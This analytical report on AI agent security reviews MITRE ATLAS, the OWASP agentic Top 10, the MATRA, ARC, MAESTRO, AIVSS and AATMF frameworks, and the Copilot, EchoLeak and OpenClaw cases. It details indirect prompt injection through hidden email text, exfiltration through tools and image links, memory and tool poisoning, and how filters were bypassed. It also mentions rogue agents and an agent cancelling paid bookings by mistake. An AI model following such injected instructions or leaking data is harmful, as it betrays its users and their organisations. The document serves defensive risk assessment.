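| Definition and Instructions | In the description that the model reads | A calendar tool's description tells the model to include private files in its requests |
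| Implementation | In the tool's program code | An email tool sends each message and secretly copies it to the attacker |
| Runtime Response | In the results that the tool returns | A search tool adds instructions to otherwise correct results |

A malicious tool description can affect an agent that never uses the tool, because the descriptions of all connected tools may be in the same prompt. One tool's description can thus change how the agent uses another, a variant known as tool shadowing. A malicious implementation needs no prompt injection. The company can lose its mail even if the model behaves perfectly, so testing the model alone would not reveal the attack.

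ATLAS lists publishing such a tool as AI Agent Tools, a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, the attacker first publishes a harmless version, waits until people rely on it and then releases a malicious update. Modify AI Agent Configuration covers changes to the agent's settings, such as its standing instructions, knowledge sources or approval rules. These changes persist across sessions and affect every agent that shares the settings.

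SAF-MCP has more specific defences for this capability than ATLAS does. Cryptographic Integrity for Tool Descriptions detects changes to a tool's description, and Tool and Package Pinning keeps the agent on a version the company has chosen. Both help against a malicious update, but not against a tool that was already malicious when the company approved it. A fixed description also doesn't stop a remote server from returning hostile results.

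SAF-MCP rates both mitigations High, which it defines as preventing at least 80% of the attacks they target. Its overview gives no test results to support these percentages. Of the 48 mitigations in its table, 26 are rated High and none Low, though the project's own summary counts 27 as High. The table also lists "Behavioral Monitoring" as High and "Behavioural Monitoring" as Medium-High. The ratings are best read as the contributors' opinions, so they don't justify using 80% in a company's risk calculation.

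### Working with other agents

An agent may pass work to other agents and act on their replies. Each reply could contain an injection, and it comes from a source the agent has reason to trust. LLM Prompt Self-Replication covers an injection that makes a model repeat the malicious text in its output, where the next model will read it. For example, the company's assistant might include the hidden paragraph in its summary of the sales letter, and a colleague's assistant might then read the summary.

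Trent recommends that agents prove their identity to each other and sign their messages. This stops an outsider from posing as one of the company's agents. But an agent that has followed instructions in a hostile email can still send messages with a valid signature, so the receiving agent also needs limits on what it will do at another agent's request.

### From a hostile email to leaked documents

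The capabilities are more dangerous in combination. The theft of the contract prices uses three of them (reading outside content, searching private documents and calling tools). The table maps the steps of the theft to ATLAS and gives a mitigation for each step where the company could stop it.

| What happens | Tactic | Technique | Possible break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider writes instructions for the assistant and refines them | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting | None, since the company can't see this step |
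| The outsider hides them in a sales letter, in white type | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Generative AI Guardrails, which inspect text before the model gets it |
| The letter arrives in an employee's inbox | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Hard to break, since the company needs mail from strangers |
| The employee asks for a summary, and the model follows the hidden text | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components |
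| The assistant searches for the contract prices | Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
| The assistant sends the prices to an outside address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions |

AI Agent Tool Invocation also applies to the search and to the sending, if both run through tools.

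Guardrails and validation have to recognise hostile text, which an attacker can keep rewriting, but the controls on searching and sending don't depend on the wording. Permissions protect every document that the employee can't open. Approval protects all documents if the request shows the recipient and the contents and the employee reads them. An employee who approves hundreds of messages a day will stop reading. The company could ask for approval only when a message goes to an address the employee has never corresponded with, which would cover this attack with few interruptions.

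If the company blocks tools while the assistant is handling outside mail, the attacker could use the letter to tell the model to wait for the employee's next request. If every outgoing message needs approval, the attacker can get the prices out through a picture link in the summary. To get next month's prices as well, the attacker can plant a note in the assistant's memory. These variants use different techniques, but all of them work only if the model follows the hidden text and the assistant finds the prices.

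Steps that many attacks share are good places for a defence. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, and mapped attack patterns to ATLAS to find these "chokepoint techniques" in the resulting diagram. For the company's assistant, the document search is the more promising of the two steps to defend, because nobody can yet count on a model to ignore every injection. The company could stop the assistant from searching sensitive folders while a stranger's email is in the conversation. This would make the assistant somewhat less convenient, since an employee could no longer ask it to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the existing contract in one request.

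### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of security risks in web applications. It published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The table pairs each risk with the closest ATLAS technique. The explanations of the first eight risks draw on Trent.

| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Closest ATLAS technique |
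|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Untrusted content redirects the agent's aims | LLM Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful or excessive way | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A malicious or compromised component enters the system | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
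| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Generated text runs as code outside its intended limits | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious stored data affects later sessions | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in part |
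| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error or compromise spreads through connected systems | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent's output or advice too readily | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully | None |

A ranked list of risks helps an organisation decide which risks to prioritise and who should be responsible for them. Trent uses the Top 10 this way, giving each risk controls, warning signs and points for managers to review. For tool misuse, these include an inventory that lists an owner and a risk rating for every tool. A matrix of attack methods helps a security team work out how an attack would proceed, which steps to test and where to stop it.

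Paths through ATLAS and agent risks don't correspond one to one. The theft of the contract prices is a single path through ATLAS, but it involves both Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse and Exploitation, so a team that counted incidents by risk might count it twice. One risk can also cover several paths. Agent Goal Hijack includes instructions in emails, search results, tool outputs and messages from other agents, so a team that marks it as dealt with after testing the assistant with one hostile email has left most of it untested.

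The ranking also concerns agents in general. Unexpected Code Execution ranks fifth, but it hardly matters for an assistant that can't run code and may belong at the top for an agent that repairs software. Methods that derive risks from a system's design can reorder the list to better suit that system.

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published in November 2026, explains how to build a safe agent, which the Top 10 doesn't cover in any detail. It discusses system architecture, access controls, protection while the agent is running, and testing, for both single agents and groups of them.

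### Failures without an attacker

Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents have no close match in ATLAS because ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal, and neither risk needs an attacker. If the company's assistant sends one customer's contract prices to another by attaching the wrong file, the damage may be as great as in the theft. But the mistake doesn't count as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, because MITRE defines that technique as sending data to an adversary rather than to another customer.

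Cascading failures are also hard to place in a catalogue of individual actions, because the fault lies partly in how the company connected its agents. Suppose the assistant misreads a supplier's letter and enters a wrong price in a shared list. A second agent uses the list to write quotations, and a third sends invoices based on the quotations. The second and third agents do their jobs correctly but spread the error. An attacker could start the same sequence with a false letter, in which case ATLAS would cover the letter but not the spread. The usual defence is to limit how far an error can travel, for example by having a person check any large change to the price list before other agents use it.

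The ATLAS matrix includes some model mistakes once an attacker exploits them. For example, models sometimes invent the name of a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register that name and upload a malicious package under it, which ATLAS lists as Publish Hallucinated Entities (Demonstrated). MITRE notes that different models can invent the same name, so one package might affect users of several models.

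The AI Agents Attack Matrix allows for mistakes as well as attacks, because Zenity Labs' threat models include a "confused AI". An assessor can take an action from the catalogue, such as sending a document or deleting a file, and work out what would happen if the assistant did it unprompted. This works well for techniques near the end of an attack but poorly for Reconnaissance or Resource Development, because a confused assistant doesn't prepare an attack. A company that records mistakes and attacks under the same technique should mark which is which, because a better model might make fewer mistakes but be just as easy to attack.

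The distinction also affects the choice of defence. Filters for hostile instructions can't prevent an honest mistake, but narrow permissions, approval for risky messages and the ability to undo changes help in both cases. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand issued joint guidance with similar advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Trent, the agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature.

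It can be hard to tell a mistake from an attack. In the company's outbox, a price list the assistant sent to the wrong customer by mistake looks much like one it sent on a stranger's instructions. To tell which happened, an investigator needs a record of everything the assistant had read before it sent the message, including text the employee never saw.

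## Expert analysis of a system's design

An analyst can work out a good deal about an agent's risks from its design, before anyone attacks it. The analyst needs to know what the agent reads, which tools and permissions it has, and where its output goes. Among the methods for doing this, MATRA starts from the possible harm, Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework starts from what the agent can do, and MAESTRO starts from the system's layers of technology.

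### MATRA: from harm back to attack

MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts a risk-assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency, and divides the assessment into four stages (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026).

The analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and marks the points where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The analyst also uses the diagram to list the system's assets, which for the company's assistant would include the mailbox, the internal documents and the assistant's memory.

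Next, the people responsible for the system rate how badly the business would be damaged if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means the business would recover quickly, and High means it would recover slowly or not at all. The raters consider both accidents and attacks, but only attackers who have a motive and a way to get into the system. The serious cases become impact scenarios.

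In the third stage, the analyst builds an attack tree for each scenario, working down from the harm to the particular ways of causing it. A tree for the theft of the contract prices would have these levels:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Impact scenario | An outsider obtains the current contract prices |
| Objectives, both necessary | Control the assistant's behaviour; get the prices out of the company |
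| Techniques | Indirect prompt injection; exfiltration through a tool; exfiltration through a link in the answer |
| Vectors | Hidden text in a sales letter; a message to an outside address; a picture that the chat window fetches |

The analyst takes techniques from catalogues such as ATLAS and uses the diagram to find the vectors, which are the concrete routes through the system. A technique with no vector doesn't apply to that system. When MITRE adds a technique, the analyst can see which objective it would serve and revise only that part of the tree.

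The last stage is to estimate likelihood and risk. For each vector, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires, then judges how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table combines the two ratings into Low, Moderate or High. An attacker will choose the easiest route to an objective, so each objective takes the rating of its most likely vector. All the objectives have to succeed, so the scenario takes the rating of its least likely objective. A second table combines this likelihood with the impact:

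| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 9 is Very High, 6 is High, and 3 and 4 are both Moderate. A frequent nuisance and an unlikely disaster can both score 3, so a company should keep the likelihood and impact ratings alongside the score.

The rule for combining likelihoods is simple enough to check by hand, but it can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker can try three independent routes to the same objective, each with a one-in-three chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 70%, but the rule counts only the best single route. If a scenario instead requires two independent objectives that each have a 50% chance, the chance of achieving both is 25%, but the rule rates the scenario as if it required only one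 of them. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and advise analysts to look at all the feasible routes as well as the easiest.

### How design choices changed the risk of OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues tried MATRA on OpenClaw, the agent for which MITRE mapped attack patterns to ATLAS. They modelled a developer who runs an online booking service alone. The agent takes the developer's instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer and can change the live customer database. The analysis produced nine impact scenarios, eight of them with High impact. These are the results for the three that the researchers worked through in detail:

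| Scenario | Default risk | Controls added | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious customer steals other customers' records | 9 | Sandbox with no network access | 9 |
| The same theft | 9 | The sandbox, an allow-list of email recipients, and removal of suspicious links from replies | 3 |
| A competitor makes the agent overload the database | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

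The sandbox did not change the first score because only some of the tools ran inside it. It stopped the agent from sending records out with a command, but the email tool ran outside it, and Telegram would still fetch a picture whose address contained the stolen data. One open route was enough to keep the rating at High. A company that bought the sandbox because of its description would have closed one route without making the theft much harder.

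The allow-list blocks theft by email whether the hostile instructions reached the agent in a customer's message, on a web page or in a file. The best use of an attack tree is to find controls like this, which block many paths at once. Van hamme and colleagues left the likelihood of injection at High throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. All the improvement came from limiting what the agent could do after an injection.

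Read-only access is a less convincing solution. In the researchers' example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves out the payment condition and cancels paid bookings too. Read-only access would prevent this mistake, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Their other suggestion, requiring a person to confirm each change before it becomes permanent, would still let the agent do the task.

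The impact assessment rates accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High. MATRA gives a scenario the highest rating from any source, so this accident counts as High. With a Moderate rating, it would have scored 4 instead of 6 by default, and 2 instead of 3 with read-only access.

These scores are judgements about a modelled deployment that nobody attacked, and a High likelihood doesn't correspond to any number of thefts a year. Van hamme and colleagues suggest improving the ratings with red-team benchmarks or operating logs. Even without such data, the analysis shows that the sandbox leaves two routes open, and anyone can check this against the design.

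### From capabilities to controls

A company with dozens of agents may not have time to draw attack trees for all of them. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe a quicker method from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework looks for risks in three places. The first is an agent's components: the model, instructions, tools and memory. The second is the design of the whole system, including how agents are connected, what each may access and how people monitor them. The third is its capabilities, of which the framework lists 13:

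| Group | Capability | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning & Goal Management | Break a broad instruction into steps and adjust the plan |
| Cognitive | Agent Delegation | Give tasks to other agents and coordinate them |
| Cognitive | Tool Use | Choose the right tool for a task |
| Interaction | Natural Language Communication | Converse with people |
| Interaction | Multimodal Understanding & Generation | Handle images, sound or video |
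| Interaction | Official Communication | Publish or send statements for the organisation without human oversight |
| Interaction | Business Transactions | Make payments, bookings or other commitments |
| Interaction | Internet & Search Access | Search the web |
| Interaction | Computer Use | Operate a screen, mouse and keyboard |
| Interaction | Other Programmatic Interfaces | Exchange data with other software |
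| Operational | Code Execution | Write and run programs |
| Operational | File & Data Management | Read, change and organise files and databases |
| Operational | System Management | Change settings, access rights and computing resources |

Khoo and colleagues start from capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. Rules for searching the web also last longer than rules for every search tool on the market, which would soon be out of date. Developers without security training can also understand the list of capabilities.

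To choose a control for a capability, the assessor first asks how the capability could fail. The agent might make a mistake, an outsider might manipulate it, or a tool might malfunction. The assessor then names the resulting hazard, such as a data breach or the spread of false information. The capability, failure and hazard together form an entry in the organisation's risk register. Khoo and colleagues advise keeping only entries supported by research or real cases, much as the catalogues do.

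Each entry comes with controls at one of three levels: those the organisation must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and those recommended for high-risk systems. For prompt injection through malicious websites, the controls are to scan input for attacks, filter web content before it enters the prompt, and search through structured interfaces instead of scraping pages. The first two could be adapted to the company assistant's email, but the third is specific to the web.

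The organisation then rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and sets a minimum for each. In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 applicable risks. The company requires an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. Injection through websites stays on the list, with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 5, because it has happened in real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system.

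In the other example, an agent that writes and deploys web apps has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain. The difference between 10 and 25 exaggerates the difference between the agents, because only the second company keeps risks with a likelihood of 3. Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can also exclude a potentially disastrous risk. In the first company, one with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no explicit controls. A company using ARC should review its highest-impact risks separately, however unlikely they seem.

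ARC also shows how a small design change can remove a capability. The company's assistant has the Official Communication capability if it sends messages to customers on its own. Requiring an employee to approve each message removes that capability, and the associated risks no longer apply in the same way. But a form that developers fill in about their own system won't show whether employees read the messages they approve.

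### Seven layers of a system

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) covers parts of a system that a list of capabilities can miss. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers:

| Layer | What belongs to it | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | Agents in use, their users and the marketplaces that list them | An attacker gets an agent to misuse its tools |
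| 6. Security and Compliance | Security controls across all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI system that looks for intruders |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker falsifies monitoring data to hide an attack |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one server to others |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | Software for building agents | A software library contains malicious code |
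| 2. Data Operations | Databases and document search | An attacker plants false documents |
| 1. Foundation Models | The underlying model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |

The analyst breaks the system into these layers, looks for threats in each, and then for attacks that cross between layers. The remaining steps are to rate each threat's likelihood and impact, plan defences, put them in place and monitor the results. The search across layers matters most for the company's assistant, because stealing the contract prices involves the model, the document search and the sending tool. An analyst who studied each layer separately might find nothing seriously wrong in any of them.

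It can also be unclear which layer a threat belongs to. Huang doesn't list prompt injection by name under any layer, although it appears later in the article as a threat to conversational agents. One analyst might put it under the model and another under the software that passes text to the model. Their counts of threats per layer would then differ even if they agreed about the attack.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to study Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and found 48 threats. Digital signatures protect the details of a payment once someone has approved it, but not the product pages and tool results that shape the purchase beforehand. The threats also depended on how a company set up the system. If the buyer's and seller's agents share an MCP server, an attacker who takes over that server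 can influence both sides of the sale. No complete public test system existed, so the researchers built one and demonstrated attacks covering the eight highest-scoring threats.

Khoo and colleagues object that this kind of threat modelling is very complex for developers without security training. That is a fair objection to using MAESTRO for every small agent, but the extra work is easier to justify for a payment system or an assistant with access to all of a company's documents. A company could use ARC to sort its agents and then apply MATRA or MAESTRO to the few that could do serious damage.

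### How AIVSS turns judgements into a score

Organisations often want a single number to help them decide what to fix first. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. AIVSS then raises the score according to how much the agent's characteristics could worsen the flaw. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

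The calculation has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if the characteristic is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. Scores are Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

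Take the step at which the company's assistant follows the hidden paragraph. Aviv and colleagues give a similar step, the poisoning of a shopping agent's context, a CVSS score of 8.3. An attacker can do it over the internet, without special access, while the victim uses the agent normally. Their score reflects damage to the integrity of a purchase rather than a loss of secrets, so it is only a stand-in here. The ten factors for the assistant might be:

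| Factor | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It sends messages without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and send, but only with a few tools |
| Language | 1.0 | Ordinary text determines which tools it uses |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses mail and documents but few other signals |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same request can lead to different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The company keeps partial logs |
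| Persistence | 1.0 | It remembers past sessions |
| Identity | 0.0 | It always acts as the same employee |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It can't change its own tools or code |

The sum is 5.5. With a working demonstration and no defences, the uplift is 1.7 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.9, and the final score is 9.2. Changing one judgement at a time gives these results:

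| Change | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | Critical |
| Autonomy falls from 1.0 to 0.5 | 9.1 | Critical |
| The attack is only theoretical | 8.8 | High |
| Defences are partial | 7.6 | High |
| Defences are strong | 6.2 | Medium |

A one-grade change in autonomy moves the score by only 0.1, because the ten factors together can raise it only from 8.3 to 10. A one-grade change in mitigation moves it by 1.6. If the company starts requiring approval for messages to new addresses, an assessor who records the change as reduced autonomy gets 9.1, while one who records it as a partial defence gets 7.6.

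The agent's characteristics matter more when a flaw has a low CVSS score. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its memory or tools, because fixing the original flaw would do little.

OWASP warns against averaging the scores or treating small differences within a band as meaningful. It does treat differences between bands as meaningful, which is risky near a boundary. If the factors for the company's assistant added up to 3.5, the score would be 8.9, or High. If they added up to 4, it would be 9.0, or Critical. The bands also separate the risks poorly, since seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are Critical and three are High, although their CVSS scores range from Low to Critical.

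The grades leave room for interpretation too. OWASP's rubric gives the top self-modification grade only to agents that can change their tools or control flow, or can write or run code. Yet one of its examples gives that grade to a public-relations agent that only retrieves poisoned documents. Aviv and colleagues apply the factor more strictly, only where an agent can change its own code, instructions, settings or model while running. OWASP set the mitigation values by consensus and plans to adjust them as organisations report how well their defences work.

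The version of the formula can affect the score more than any single grade. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the factors, and got 7.2 for the poisoned shopping agent. The same numbers give 9.4 in version 0.8, which would raise the threat from High to Critical without any change in the system or the attack. An assessor therefore has to record the version with every score.

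### AATMF's risk rating

AATMF multiplies its factors. SnailSploit's *AATMF v3.1 · Volume I* gives this formula:

Risk = (L × I × E) ÷ 6 × (D ÷ 6) × R × C

L is likelihood, I is impact, E is how easy the attack is, D is how hard it is to detect and R is how hard it is to recover from, each graded from 1 to 5. C is a cost factor from 0.5 to 2.0. If the theft of the contract prices gets 4 for each of the first four factors, 5 for recovery because the outsider will still know the prices, and 1.5 for cost, the result is 53.3. Raising likelihood from 4 to 5 increases the result by a quarter, to 66.7. Changing a single grade therefore affects the result much more than changing one of the ten factors in AIVSS.

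Both results fall in AATMF's lowest band, Info, which requires no action. The problem is the scale, because the formula gives only about 174 with every factor at its maximum, while High starts at 200 and Critical at 250. SnailSploit's own worked example, a common attack with a "complete safety bypass", scores 25. But SnailSploit lists scores from 210 to 275 for its 16 techniques against agents, including 235 for Data Exfiltration via Agent, so those scores can't have come from the published formula.

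Other pages from the project don't resolve the problem. SnailSploit's *AATMF vs MITRE ATLAS* gives the same formula with different ranges, which put every score in the lowest band, because the maximum is 45 and that band runs up to 49. C measures how far the damage could spread on that page, economic damage in Volume I, and how cheap the attack is to carry out in AATMF's *About · the framework & the group*. An assessor can still use AATMF's list of attack procedures, but should ignore its risk scores until the project publishes a formula that reproduces them.

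### Whether analysts agree

If competent analysts would give the same system very different scores, a score depends as much on the analyst as on the system. There appears to be no published study comparing the results of independent analysts who applied MATRA, ARC or version 0.8 of AIVSS to the same agent. Aviv and colleagues asked eight raters to score threats to the payment protocol, to test whether independent experts would choose the same AIVSS bands. That study covers one protocol and uses the older formula, so even perfect agreement would not show that analysts using the current version would agree.

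Research on ordinary software gives some reason for caution. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several established systems for scoring vulnerabilities, including CVSS, which rates severity, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Once the researchers had sorted the scores into bands, CVSS and EPSS agreed no more often than chance would predict, partly because they measure different things. The result shows that the choice of scoring system can change which flaws a company fixes first, but it doesn't show that two people using CVSS would disagree.

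The company can check its analysts' work with little effort by having two of them score the assistant separately, write down a reason for each grade and then compare notes. With AIVSS, they should start with the mitigation factor, where a disagreement of one grade changes the example's score by about 1.5 points. If one analyst rates the approval step as a strong defence and the other as a weak one, they can look at how employees actually use it.

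## Case reports from red teams and real incidents

If someone has already carried out an attack, AIVSS gives it a higher threat multiplier and ATLAS gives the technique a higher maturity level. Both ratings depend on case reports, in which a researcher or investigator describes one attack on one system. Such a report can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

### How a report becomes a catalogue entry

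An ATLAS case study starts with somebody's account of an attack, such as a blog post, a conference talk or an incident report. An analyst then turns the account into a structured record:

1. The analyst classifies the event as an Incident (a real attack) or an Exercise (a demonstration by researchers) and records the actor, the target and the date.
2. The analyst splits the story into steps and links each step to the one that follows.
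3. Each step gets a technique, the tactic it served and a sentence or two on what happened.
4. If no technique fits a step, the analyst can propose a new one. If the event is better evidence than the catalogue had before, a technique's maturity level can rise.

Matching written reports to a catalogue takes judgement. MITRE (2024) trains analysts to do this for ATT&CK, but mistakes still happen. In one ATLAS case study, a researcher typed instructions straight into an agent's control page. This is direct prompt injection, but MITRE recorded it as indirect, so a count of indirect injection cases from the data file would be one too high.

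New entries are harder to add to ATT&CK, where MITRE prioritises commonly used behaviour with clear public references and updates the content about every six months. ATLAS has monthly releases, and Cunningham and Dotter also describe a rapid-response process for analysing major AI security events soon after they happen.

### Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

In August 2024, Zenity's researchers showed that an outsider could use an email to make Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps. The table's last column shows which techniques entered ATLAS through Zenity's work on this case.

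| Step | What happened | Technique | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers found that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even unopened ones | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Yes |
| 2 | They used Copilot to develop the attack | AI-Enabled Product or Service | No |
| 3 | They worked out which markers separate the parts of Copilot's prompt | Discover LLM System Information: Special Character Sets | Yes |
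| 4 | They worked out what Copilot calls its search function and its emails | Discover LLM System Information: System Instruction Keywords | Yes |
| 5 | They wrote a text that would come up when somebody asked for the supplier's bank details | Retrieval Content Crafting | Yes |
| 6 | They refined the hidden instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot | LLM Prompt Crafting | Yes |
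| 7 | They emailed the text to a user | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | No |
| 8 | They disguised the malicious part so that the recipient wouldn't notice it | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Yes |
| 9 | The email stayed in Copilot's index, ready for later searches | RAG Poisoning | Yes |
| 10 | Part of the email passed for an extract from a real document | False RAG Entry Injection | Yes |
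| 11 | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | No |
| 12 | Copilot's search used only the attacker's email and ignored other sources | AI Agent Tool Invocation | No |
| 13 | The answer cited a source that looked trustworthy | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citation Manipulation | Yes |
| 14 | A victim might then pay the attacker | External Harms: Financial Harm | No |

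The researchers attacked Microsoft's actual product and demonstrated every step up to the false answer. Step 14 is a prediction, because nobody sent any money. An accounts department that phones suppliers to confirm new bank details would probably have stopped the payment regardless of Copilot's answer.

Microsoft first blocked the researchers' specific prompts but left the route itself open. In the statement that MITRE reproduces, it said it was investigating and would keep improving its protections, but it didn't name a change to the way Copilot handles outside email. In May 2025, researchers at Aim Security used the same route for an attack called EchoLeak. Their email made Copilot search the user's files and send sensitive information to an outside address, without the user opening the email or clicking anything. The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences, including its prompt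 injection filter. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

EchoLeak is the closest published match to the theft of the contract prices. It shows that such a theft was possible against Copilot, a widely used assistant with professional defences. The theft may no longer be possible, even against Copilot, so the company would have to test its own assistant.

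Zenity Labs count 8 techniques and 4 sub-techniques in this first group, though their announcement describes only 3 of the sub-techniques. The fourth is probably the one for extracting an assistant's standing instructions, which ATLAS numbers directly after the two on special characters and keywords.

Nine of the 14 steps use entries from this group. The case study can't independently support those techniques, because researchers derived them from the same attack. Attacks by other researchers provide better support. For example, six months before Zenity's demonstration, an independent security researcher planted false memories in ChatGPT by hiding instructions in a shared Google document. MITRE matched two steps of that attack to LLM Prompt Crafting and LLM Prompt Obfuscation, so these two techniques have worked for different people on different companies' products.

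MITRE also revises old case studies. The Copilot record dates from March 2025, but step 7 uses a technique that MITRE created the following October. A company that counts how often each technique appears in the case studies could therefore see the numbers change without any new attack.

### The OpenClaw investigation

In early 2026, security researchers published a series of attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that Van hamme and colleagues later analysed with MATRA. MITRE studied four of the attacks and published its findings on 9 February, six days after the last one. The table shows what the researchers did and whether each attack used the three techniques MITRE found most common.

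| Date | What the researchers showed | Prompt injection | Tool invocation | Changed agent settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet. Through them, a researcher could read stored passwords and run commands. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 26 January | The same researcher published an add-on, or "skill", with hidden instructions, and strangers' agents ran it. | Yes | Yes | No |
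| 1 February | One click on a malicious link let an attacker switch off OpenClaw's safety settings and run commands on the user's computer. | No | No | Yes |
| 3 February | A web page made OpenClaw install lasting instructions, after which it took orders from the researchers' server. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MITRE looked for common techniques by mapping each attack to ATLAS, combining the four sequences in one diagram and identifying the steps that recurred. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), a short announcement of the results, calls these steps "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

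That description goes further than the evidence supports. MITRE classes all four cases as exercises, so they show what researchers relied on. None of the three techniques appears in every case. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped the one-click attack, which exploited an ordinary software flaw and did not need to manipulate the model. Four cases from ten days are also too few to estimate what attackers usually do, especially since one person was responsible for two of them.

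The diagram is more useful for choosing defences. Each of the four attacks either got the agent to misuse a tool or changed its settings, so a company running OpenClaw would have good reason to limit the tools and lock the settings. Changed settings were the harder problem at the time. MITRE listed several mitigations for prompt injection but marked those for changed settings as "Still Under Investigation".

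MITRE also reports that it found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". It doesn't identify the seven, but four techniques in the July 2026 data file have a creation date of 30 January and appear in these cases:

- Escape to Host
- Exploitation for Credential Access
- Exploitation for Defense Evasion
- AI Agent, which means using a victim's agent to pass on the attacker's commands

The first three link to existing ATT&CK entries, so they were new to ATLAS but not to attackers. MITRE itself says that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, which makes it hard to call them "unique".

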